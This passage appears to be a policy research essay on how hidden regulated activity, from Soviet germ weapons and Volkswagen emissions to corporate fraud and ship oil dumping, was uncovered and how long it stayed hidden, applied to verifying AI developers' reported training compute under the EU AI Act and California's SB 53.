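# How concealed regulated activity has been uncovered, how long it took, and what that implies for underreported AI compute

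## What counts as concealment, discovery and delay

Concealed regulated activity is any activity that an actor hides or misstates even though a law, treaty or reporting duty limits it or requires the actor to disclose it. These rules include arms treaties that ban some weapons and cap others, catch quotas set by fisheries commissions, environmental laws that restrict emissions, and securities laws that require firms to publish their losses.

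An activity counts as concealed only if a rule applies to it and someone hides it. A company that keeps a recipe secret doesn't meet this definition because no rule requires it to disclose the recipe, and neither does a factory that openly exceeds its emissions limit, because it hides nothing. Honest errors don't count either, although outsiders often can't tell an error from a lie until they see internal documents.

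Lawmakers have begun to attach duties to the amount of computing that goes into an AI model. A developer near a legal threshold therefore has a reason to underreport its computing, and a state under some future treaty might have a reason to hide a data centre. Older cases of hidden weapons programmes, emissions, fish catches and financial losses are the best available evidence on how such concealment is discovered and how long that takes.

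### Declared and undeclared facilities

An actor can give a false figure for a facility that the regulator knows about, or it can hide the whole facility. The Soviet whaling fleet sent false catch figures to the International Whaling Commission for decades, but the commission knew that the fleet existed. Syria built a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons.

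A declared facility is a site whose existence the operator has reported to the regulator or inspectorate, even if the reported figures are false. An undeclared facility is a site whose existence the operator has hidden. Inspectors can go straight to a declared facility and check its figures, but they first have to find an undeclared one, and even a perfect audit of every declared site may not help them do that. The IAEA's safeguards (its system of reports, measurements and inspections) long concentrated on declared material. The Additional Protocol, an agreement available to states since 1997, gives the agency wider access and more information to look for undeclared material.

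Writers on AI verification make much the same division. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) separate developers who under-report the computing behind a model from those who fail to report a large training run at all. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) further divide undeclared computing into unaccounted use of known data centres and use of hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A secret training run in a known data centre therefore belongs with cases of false figures, because the building is declared but its accounts are wrong. An inspector would look for unaccounted chip-hours rather than a hidden building.

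### Detection channels

A detection channel is the kind of source that first gave outsiders credible evidence of the activity. The known cases fall into six groups:

- Employees and defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a germ-weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited.
- Physical traces. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that levels of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, were falling too slowly, which pointed to new production somewhere.
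- Accounts that do not add up. In 2006 a review of Japanese fish markets pointed to far more southern bluefin tuna than Japan's fleet had reported catching.
- Outside investigators. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which Volkswagen diesels emitted nitrogen oxides well above the legal limit.
- Official inspectors and intelligence agencies. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the Syrian reactor in 2007.
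- Collapse or voluntary disclosure. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian biologists released the whaling fleet's true catch records.

Some cases could fit more than one group. An employee who sends documents to a newspaper counts under employees, because the reporter received the evidence from an insider. A scientist who detects a gas in an air sample could count under outside investigators or physical traces, depending on whether the discovery came from the sample itself or from someone's decision to test a particular suspect.

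### The two clocks

The question "How long did it stay hidden?" has several answers, as an invented case shows. Suppose a chemical plant makes a banned refrigerant gas and reports that it makes none.

| Date | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | The plant begins secret production | – |
| June 2013 | A university chemist notices odd readings downwind but cannot tie them to a source | 3 years 3 months |
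| September 2014 | A technician gives the plant's real production logs to an environmental group | 4 years 6 months |
| February 2015 | A newspaper publishes the story | 4 years 11 months |
| March 2016 | Government inspectors confirm it and the company admits it | 6 years |

The concealment period runs from the start of the hidden activity until outsiders first obtain credible evidence of it. Here it lasts four and a half years and ends with the technician's logs. The confirmation lag runs from that first evidence to an official finding or an admission, which here takes another year and a half.

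For the same plant, the delay is three years and three months if measured to the chemist's first suspicion, and six years if measured to the admission. Suspicion is a poor endpoint because outsiders suspect many things that turn out to be false, and people tend to remember the hunches that came true. Admission is easier to date, but the delay then reflects the speed of inspectors and lawyers as well as the company's skill at hiding. Using admission also excludes any case in which the company never confesses and no authority rules. The date when outsiders first held credible evidence is harder to fix than either, since somebody has to judge what counts as credible. A reasonable test is whether the evidence was specific enough for a competent outsider to check, such as a document, a sample, a photograph, or testimony from a witness with direct knowledge.

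The "outside hands" that end concealment can be an intelligence agency's as well as the public's. If an agency obtains good photographs and keeps them secret for five years, the concealment period ended when the agency got them, and the published record will overstate its length until somebody declassifies the date. The starting date can be just as hard to establish, because often only whoever concealed the activity knows it. If the activity was legal before a rule took effect, the period should be counted from the date of the rule.

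If concealment periods are long, a regulator needs better ways of finding hidden activity, whereas long confirmation lags mean it already has the evidence but lacks the powers, staff or will to act on it. Estimates of the annual detection rate, the chance that an activity still hidden at the start of a year is discovered during it, depend only on the concealment period. For AI, both the concealment period and the confirmation lag may have to be short. A developer typically finishes a full training run in two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a delay that would seem quick at the chemical plant could last several times as long as the run.

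People tend to credit a discovery to whoever announced it. In the invented refrigerant case, the newspaper would probably get the public credit and the ministry's annual report would list a successful inspection, though both relied on the technician speaking up. Accounts of the Volkswagen affair tend to start in September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company, although the road tests were done more than a year earlier. A government that credited its inspectors with the refrigerant case might hire more inspectors and neglect the people who tip them off. Researchers on corporate fraud therefore record whoever first revealed a case separately from those who later confirmed or publicised it.

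### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures speed, not total operations. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

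Developers can estimate the number from the hardware or from the model. The hardware estimate is

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate from the model starts with its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training tokens, the fragments of text that it learns from. For standard language models a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 14.4 trillion tokens also comes to about 3.5 × 10^25.

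Real figures rarely match so well. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one innocent reason. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that a developer honestly declares at 10^25 FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10^25 operations on the chips. The Commission's guidelines ask for estimates within a 30% error margin, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That is sensible, but a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.95 × 10^25 and be both within the margin and under the threshold. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had miscounted or cheated.

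An omission is concealment only if the rule clearly required the missing item. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the long first phase of learning from bulk data) made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*. Developers now also spend heavily on later training for reasoning, on synthetic data and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and the rules often don't account for this work.

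### Who must report, and who checks

The EU has the most detailed rules on reporting compute. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as "general-purpose" under the AI Act if it was trained with 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Erben and colleagues recommended raising that threshold to 10^26, but the European Commission's *Article 51* still set it at 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

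The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer itself to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and to supply the information that demonstrates this. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model that nobody notified it about, or one below the threshold on other criteria, so reporting a false figure does not guarantee that a model avoids designation. The Commission must also ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published, which gives outsiders a chance to notice that one is missing.

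Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation. The annex in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists what it must cover, including the computational resources used for training (for example the number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can ask for it. The European Commission's *Article 91* also lets the Commission request any further information needed to assess compliance, and lets the scientific panel of independent experts ask it to do so. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

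These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

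California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts both integer and floating-point operations, and adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. Developers above this threshold must publish a transparency report for each new model, and those with annual revenues over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. None of these documents has to state how much compute the developer used, even though that number determines whether the law applies and the developer calculates it alone. Concealment in California would therefore mostly mean a developer acting as if the law did not cover it. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether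 outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws may not last, because a draft federal bill reported in September would override state AI laws and give Washington power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

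Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training above a compute threshold and companies to disclose the existence and location of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At theoretical peak, such a cluster would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours. The cluster rule was the closest that American regulation has come to a register of declared facilities for AI. The EU's notification duty and SB 53 both apply to models, not sites.

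*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them or of establishing that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The powers that took effect in August only partly change this. The AI Office can now compel documents and, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. That access might help verify the parameter count, but it would not show how many tokens the developer trained on or how long the chips ran.

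The Office can still compare a developer's hardware estimate with its model-based estimate and its energy use, which Erben and colleagues consider highly feasible. But they concede that this comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies every input. Cloud companies hold independent records of chip use, but Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Commission has the legal authority to demand those records. People with inside knowledge can share it more easily. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure Whistleblower Tool for people who work with model developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on their models.

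## Who uncovers corporate fraud, and how quickly

Two large collections of fraud cases record who or what first exposed each fraud and how long it had lasted. One covers big American companies accused of deceiving their investors, and the other covers people around the world who stole from their employers or otherwise cheated them. Employees play a large part in exposing fraud in both, but the offences differ too much for the figures to be simply pooled.

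### When companies deceive investors

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 securities class actions, in which shareholders sue a company together. American law firms file these suits after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so a serious fraud that became public would probably have led to one. The bigger risk was including suits with no merit. Dyck and colleagues kept only suits against domestic firms with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that concerned the conduct of outsiders such as underwriters. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements, which left 216.

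These cases remain allegations. Almost all were settled with no admission of wrongdoing, so the sample probably includes negligence and some honest mistakes as well as deliberate deceit.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify whoever started the exposure. A research assistant and at least one of the researchers coded every case separately, and the researchers coded them all again a year later. Since newspapers report most frauds first, the media got credit only if the story gave no other source. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the credit went to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, spoke up when the scandal was already coming out. The dates appear to be about right, since share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around each revelation.

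Cases uncovered by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were harder to count because these traders rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues reassigned a case to them if bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the revelation. This raised the short sellers' total from five cases to 22. The rule is generous, because some of those traders may have been acting on a rumour someone else had started.

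Managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds themselves, usually after a change of leadership or during a financial crisis. The percentages people usually quote from the study are shares of the other 152. Employees revealed 17% of those, or 12% of the full sample.

| First revealer | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by settlements and fines | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% | 17 months |
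| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% | 14 months |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% | 9 months |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% | 14 months |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% | 16 months |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% | 20 months |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 23 months |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 13 months |
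| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 14 months |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 28 months |

The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, and the auditors who check companies' accounts have the clearest duty to find this kind of fraud. Together they revealed 26 cases, the same number as employees did. Industry regulators, such as the agencies that oversee medicines or aviation, revealed twice as many as the SEC, although investor fraud was not their job. Dyck and colleagues think this is because people find fraud most easily when they see the evidence in their ordinary work. An engineer worried about safety may notice a false statement to investors, while an outside analyst has to search for it in published accounts. In their statistical model, direct access to inside information raised a potential revealer's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points.

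That advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines, while the media's share rose from 13% to almost 24%. A reporter can build a career on exposing a famous company, and a large fraud can justify months of work. Small or technical frauds attract much less media attention. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* exposed ten of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers uncovered. Some of those stories may have begun with an employee's secret tip, in which case the study understates employees' role.

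### Rewards and retaliation

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who knows of a fraud against the federal government can bring a qui tam suit on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, so healthcare employees had a chance at a reward that most other employees did not. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds in the sample (41%), but 19 of the 135 frauds elsewhere (14%). Three of the suits paid whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

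Dyck and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap between healthcare and other industries. Large rewards might attract baseless accusations, but healthcare suits were less often frivolous than suits in other industries. Employees in regulated industries might have stronger scruples, or healthcare firms might have fewer layers of management, so more employees can see what executives are doing. The gap remained after they checked both possibilities.

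The comparison still rests on seven cases, so the true healthcare share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The comparison also covers only exposed frauds. Rewards may have led employees to reveal frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or only to speak before a reporter or an auditor did. The second effect would shorten concealment without raising the number of frauds found.

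Without a reward, an employee has little to gain by speaking up and often a job to lose. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. More than a third of employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous. These figures cover only employees who decided that speaking up was worth the risk, so colleagues who stayed silent may have had even more to fear. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client at around that time, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else revealed it.

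Congress tried to change these incentives with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which restricted the consulting work that auditors could do, gave independent directors the power to hire and fire them, and strengthened checks on companies' internal controls. Auditors revealed 7 of 114 frauds (6%) before the act and 9 of 38 (24%) after it. The profession also adopted a tougher standard on fraud in October 2002, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had shown other firms that missing a fraud could destroy them. Dyck and colleagues cannot separate the effects of these changes, but the rise suggests that auditors could have found more frauds than they had reported.

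The act also protected whistleblowers from dismissal, yet the share of cases revealed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues infer that protection did not encourage more employees to come forward. However, part of the fall occurred because auditors revealed a larger share of cases, which reduced everyone else's share. Excluding the auditors' cases, the employee share fell from 20% to 17%, and the later figure is based on only five people. Employee disclosures did not surge, but the sample is too small to show that protection failed.

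Dyck and colleagues recommended rewards for exposing corporate fraud in general, and Congress created them for securities violations in 2010. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). An agency that offers rewards also has to sort through the tips it receives. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal year 2025, but two individuals sent some 12,000 of them, and only 11% of the total concerned corporate disclosures and accounts.

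The older programme, under the False Claims Act, is much larger. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the Act in fiscal year 2025, and such suits brought in more than $5.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. Health care supplied more than $5.7 billion of the year's total recoveries, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The government can recover this money because it was overcharged. A company that files a false report may not have taken any public money, in which case a whistleblower's reward has to come out of the penalty, as it does at the SEC.

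### When employees defraud their employers

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about occupational fraud, which means using one's job to enrich oneself at the employer's expense. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Theft or misuse of assets featured in 90% of the cases and falsified financial statements in only 6%.

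Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. External auditors found 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Many of the other tips came from customers and suppliers.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, but 22% lasted more than two years and 5% more than five. Durations varied with the method that finally exposed the fraud:

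| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 months |
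| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |

The fraudster's rank made at least as much difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Senior people can override controls, and their subordinates may hesitate to question them. Falsified financial statements, which usually need help from senior staff, took 24 months to come to light, compared with 9 for thefts of cash kept on the premises.

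### Do faster methods find fraud faster?

Different detection methods catch different kinds of fraud, so the table doesn't establish ACFE's conclusion that active methods such as surveillance can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones such as waiting for the police. At a retailer where some cashiers steal from the tills and some executives invent sales, cameras might catch the cashiers after six months and a tip might expose the executives after two years. Surveillance would then look four times as fast as tips, even though extra cameras would not have revealed the invented sales.

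Detection times also depend on the order in which methods get a chance to work. By the time police tell a company that an employee is stealing from it, its managers, auditors and other staff have usually had many months to notice and have missed it. A method of last resort will therefore show long durations even if it works quickly once it starts. The median loss was $66,000 for frauds found by surveillance and at least $500,000 for those that police reported, which also suggests that the police cases were harder to find. But losses grow with time, so slow detection explains some of that gap.

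The figures on hotlines have a similar weakness. Frauds lasted a median of 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without one. (ACFE gives 11 and 17 months elsewhere.) But 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also more likely to have every other control. Seventeen of the 18 controls in the survey were associated with shorter frauds. Even a code of conduct, which can't detect anything, was associated with a median of 12 months rather than 18. Part of the difference between organisations with and without hotlines is therefore probably due to how well they are run. The same caution applies to rewards for whistleblowers, which only 14% of organisations offered. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at those organisations and 12 months at the others.

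The evidence looks even weaker for ACFE's claim that employees were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip if their organisation offered training in spotting fraud. ACFE bases this on the fact that 71% of employee whistleblowers had such training and 29% did not. But 67% of all the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so about two-thirds of the whistleblowers would have had training even if it had no effect.

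The choice of cases affects the durations in ways that partly offset each other. Asking each examiner for their largest case probably favours long frauds, since losses build up over time. Requiring a finished investigation and an identified culprit leaves out the best-hidden frauds. Also, 59% of the respondents were in-house examiners, who are more likely to see cases found by a company's own hotline or audit department.

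### The closer match for misreporting to a regulator

A company that gives a regulator false figures resembles the companies in Dyck and colleagues' sample more than the thieves in ACFE's. In both cases the deception serves the organisation or its leaders, who control the records and the careers of anyone who might object. In a typical ACFE case the employer is the victim and wants to know the truth. Whistleblowers in ACFE's sample who bypassed the formal channels went most often to their direct supervisor, who usually had good reason to act. At a company that misreports on purpose, the supervisor may have approved the false figures. An internal hotline would then send the warning to the people responsible, so a shorter median among ACFE's victims is weak evidence of what such a hotline would achieve.

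Investor fraud is also an imperfect comparison. Analysts and short sellers revealed 28% of the frauds that company leaders had not disclosed themselves. They study listed companies because a false statement about profits moves the share price. Few investors would have the same reason to check a company's emissions, its catch or the computing behind an AI model. Excluding the cases revealed by analysts, short sellers, shareholders and their law firms leaves 99 of the 152. Employees were the first to expose 26% of these, industry regulators and the media 20% each, and auditors 16%. The SEC, the nearest equivalent to a regulator that receives false reports, was first in only 10%. These shares are a rough guide, because other people would eventually have exposed some of the 53 omitted cases. The auditors' share also depends on a law that requires companies to have their accounts audited every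 year, and many reporting rules have no such requirement.

In Dyck and colleagues' sample, the median fraud exposed by employees or outsiders lasted about 14 months. They measured the period over which shareholders claimed to have been misled, capped at three years, and a company may have begun falsifying its records earlier. ACFE's most comparable cases, falsified financial statements and frauds by owners and executives, lasted about two years. Both collections leave out frauds that nobody found, so 14 to 24 months is a reasonable estimate only for corporate deception that eventually comes to light. A developer could finish at least two full training runs in 14 months.

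## Employees and defectors

People who do hidden work know things that outsiders can rarely check, such as what a building is really for or which of two logbooks is true. This knowledge gets out only if one of them realises the work breaks a rule, decides to speak, and can reach someone with the power to act. Some speak from conscience, and others because they feel badly treated, fear taking the blame or hope for a reward. Many probably have several of these reasons.

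Where witnesses can report concealed activity depends on who is hiding it. A ship's engineer whose employer dumps waste can tell the coast guard at the next port. A state that breaks a treaty may also control the police, the courts and the newspapers, so a witness may have to flee abroad and talk to a foreign intelligence service.

Investigators have to check a witness's story, because the witness may be wrong, may want money or asylum, or may be repeating gossip. They compare it with what they already know, press for details they can test, and look for a document, a photograph or a second witness. If the witness names a site, they can ask to see it, although its managers may clean it up first.

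### What the West suspected about Soviet germ weapons

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The treaty took effect in March 1975. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's original draft provided for on-site checks, but the Americans and Soviets removed them. The Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing.

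Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation the government set up in 1973. Many of its plants also made medicines or veterinary products, which gave their fermenters and laboratories an innocent explanation. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat.

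Western agencies had reason to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme long before anyone defected from it. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Smithson writes that by March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had talked to other doctors treating the victims, whose symptoms did not fit infection from food or through the skin. These informants knew about an outbreak and a suspicious compound, but they could not describe a national weapons programme.

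Christopher Davis, who worked on biological weapons for British defence intelligence, recalls in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but little about the weapons themselves, and academics were openly sceptical. In *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis 2014), he also blames "nuclear blindness", his term for Western officials' inability to see any serious threat except nuclear weapons. Davis may remember his side as more certain than it was, but Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's second-in-command, gives some support from the Soviet side. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), Alibek recalls hearing that the Americans had begun demanding access to Soviet laboratories as early as 1986.

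### Why the staff kept quiet

Many employees did not know what their work was for. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 of the programme's scientists, describes four levels of access. New recruits studied questions such as what makes a bacterium dangerous, and had orders not to discuss their work with neighbouring laboratories. At the second level, managers told scientists that the research would help defend the country against an American germ-weapons programme. Scientists learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, and got details of particular weapons only at the fourth. Few people knew the full scope of the work even at their own institute.

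The Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes this to the treaty, which banned germ weapons but not nuclear ones. Even Soviet diplomats who denied the programme abroad had no official knowledge of it, though some guessed. According to Alibek and Handelman, one diplomat told Biopreparat's representatives that they were lying but kept helping to answer the Americans' complaints.

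Scientists who did know often believed that the other side was cheating too. When Alibek started work in 1975, a KGB officer told him about the treaty and said the Americans had signed it but were lying, and Alibek believed him. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had received similar briefings, though some had found them crude. The United States had itself spread this falsehood through a double agent, who told Soviet intelligence until 1971 that an American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concludes, however, that this did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

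The work also brought good pay, access to special shops and, for geneticists, a chance to do research that the state had long suppressed. Leaving was difficult. A few months into his training, Alibek secretly asked his father, a war veteran, to petition the defence minister for a transfer. The minister replied that the country could not spare him. Alibek felt trapped, then flattered. By 1988 he was first deputy chief of Biopreparat.

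An employee who wanted to object had nobody to tell. Censors controlled the press, parliament approved whatever the Communist Party proposed, and the KGB watched the staff constantly. Many of the scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. Former weapons scientists have a reason to explain their silence by stressing their ignorance and fear. Alibek, though, admits that he enjoyed the laboratory work and for a long time saw no conflict between it and his oath as a doctor.

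### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, was one of the few who could travel. His institute had built a machine that ground bacteria and viruses into fine powder, and it was studying how to spread germs from cruise missiles. He was 51, four years from compulsory retirement, and had told Alibek he was unsure whether he had achieved what he wanted. In October 1989, with Alibek's permission, he went to Paris to visit a laboratory equipment maker. When headquarters called him home early for a meeting, he defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but Leitenberg and Davis agree on October.) He was the first scientist or technician to defect from Biopreparat in the 15 years since its creation.

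Davis helped to debrief Pasechnik. British analysts had been arguing over whether any Soviet germ weapons were meant for the battlefield or for attacks that could decide a war. Pasechnik described a strategic programme, including work on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. He also explained Biopreparat's purpose and described efforts to engineer more dangerous bacteria. But internal compartmentalisation also limited what he knew. He had not worked on weapons production, and his former colleagues consoled themselves that much of what he could say about it would be hearsay.

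The British and American governments spent months on the debriefing and then protested privately. The protest came on 14 May 1990 according to the Soviet papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), but in mid-March according to Leitenberg. The Soviet leadership kept up its denials, and the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting that August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

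A joint British and American team visited four sites in January 1991, more than 14 months after Pasechnik's defection. In the meantime, Biopreparat had decided to destroy all traces of weapons work at his institute, and it already had a manual of prepared answers for staff to memorise. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis found a steel chamber whose light did not work, and one of his hosts gripped his arm to stop him using a torch. The inside of the door was badly dented. When Davis suggested that explosive tests had caused the dents, the hosts replied that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

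The team found nothing on the visit as conclusive as a filled bomb, but they knew from Pasechnik which sites to ask about and what to look for, and their hosts' explanations made little sense for civilian laboratories. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in early 1992.

The programme's concealment period was about 14 and a half years, counted from March 1975, when the treaty took effect. The confirmation lag was a little over two years. The concealment period would be only five years if it ended in March 1980, when the Defense Intelligence Agency had its informants' accounts of Sverdlovsk. That date suits the military compound, but Biopreparat stayed hidden for almost another decade.

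The public waited even longer, as Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993). A former American official told Alibek that the two governments had feared a public quarrel would endanger arms control and weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. They had also expected private pressure to end the programme, but Alibek says research and development continued for two more years.

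Alibek left in the autumn of 1992. He had resigned from Biopreparat, the KGB was watching him, and he could not find the work he wanted. He had also come to think that his career betrayed his medical oath. He contacted American officials through a friend in New York, and they offered him paid work as a consultant. Yeltsin had already admitted that the programme existed, but Alibek, who had overseen much of it, gave the Americans their first comprehensive account.

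Some parts of that account held up better than others. Smithson reports that the CIA and the US Defense Department concluded Alibek had exaggerated how much germ agent the Soviet Union could or did make, though later visits to the plant at Stepnogorsk revealed an astonishing capacity. Alibek also described a 1988 meeting about arming SS-18 intercontinental missiles with anthrax, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. Both could be right, since the Soviet Union may have planned the weapon without building it. Defectors are usually most reliable about their own work, and even a very senior one may not know whether another department completed a project.

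Defectors also take a serious personal risk. After Pasechnik left, one Biopreparat official proposed killing him, and a KGB colonel cut the discussion short. Hussein Kamel fled Iraq with some of its weapons secrets, and Iraq executed him when he returned in 1996.

### Crew members and "magic pipes"

A sailor who reports illegal dumping usually faces less danger and may earn a large reward. International rules let ships discharge engine-room water only if it contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. A separator removes the oil, a sensor checks the water, and engineers must record each discharge in an oil record book. Ports charge to take the waste, so some crews fit a bypass, called a "magic pipe", that sends it into the sea untreated. They can discharge at night, far from land, and remove the pipe before inspectors come aboard.

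The United States usually cannot prosecute a foreign ship for dumping on the high seas, but it can prosecute the ship's operator if the crew brings a false oil record book into an American port. The crime charged is therefore often the false record. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships allows a court to pay up to half of the resulting fine to whoever provided information leading to the conviction. For an engineer who earns $2,000 a month, half of a $500,000 fine would be more than ten years' pay. Judges decide whether to grant the award, and it does not include a share of fines for other crimes in the same case, such as obstruction of justice.

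One of the largest cases involved the *Caribbean Princess*, a Princess Cruise Lines ship. In August 2013 a newly hired engineer learned that colleagues had used a magic pipe to dump about 4,200 gallons of oily waste off the English coast. He left the ship at Southampton and reported the dumping to Britain's maritime agency. The chief engineer and a senior colleague had the pipe removed and ordered their subordinates to lie.

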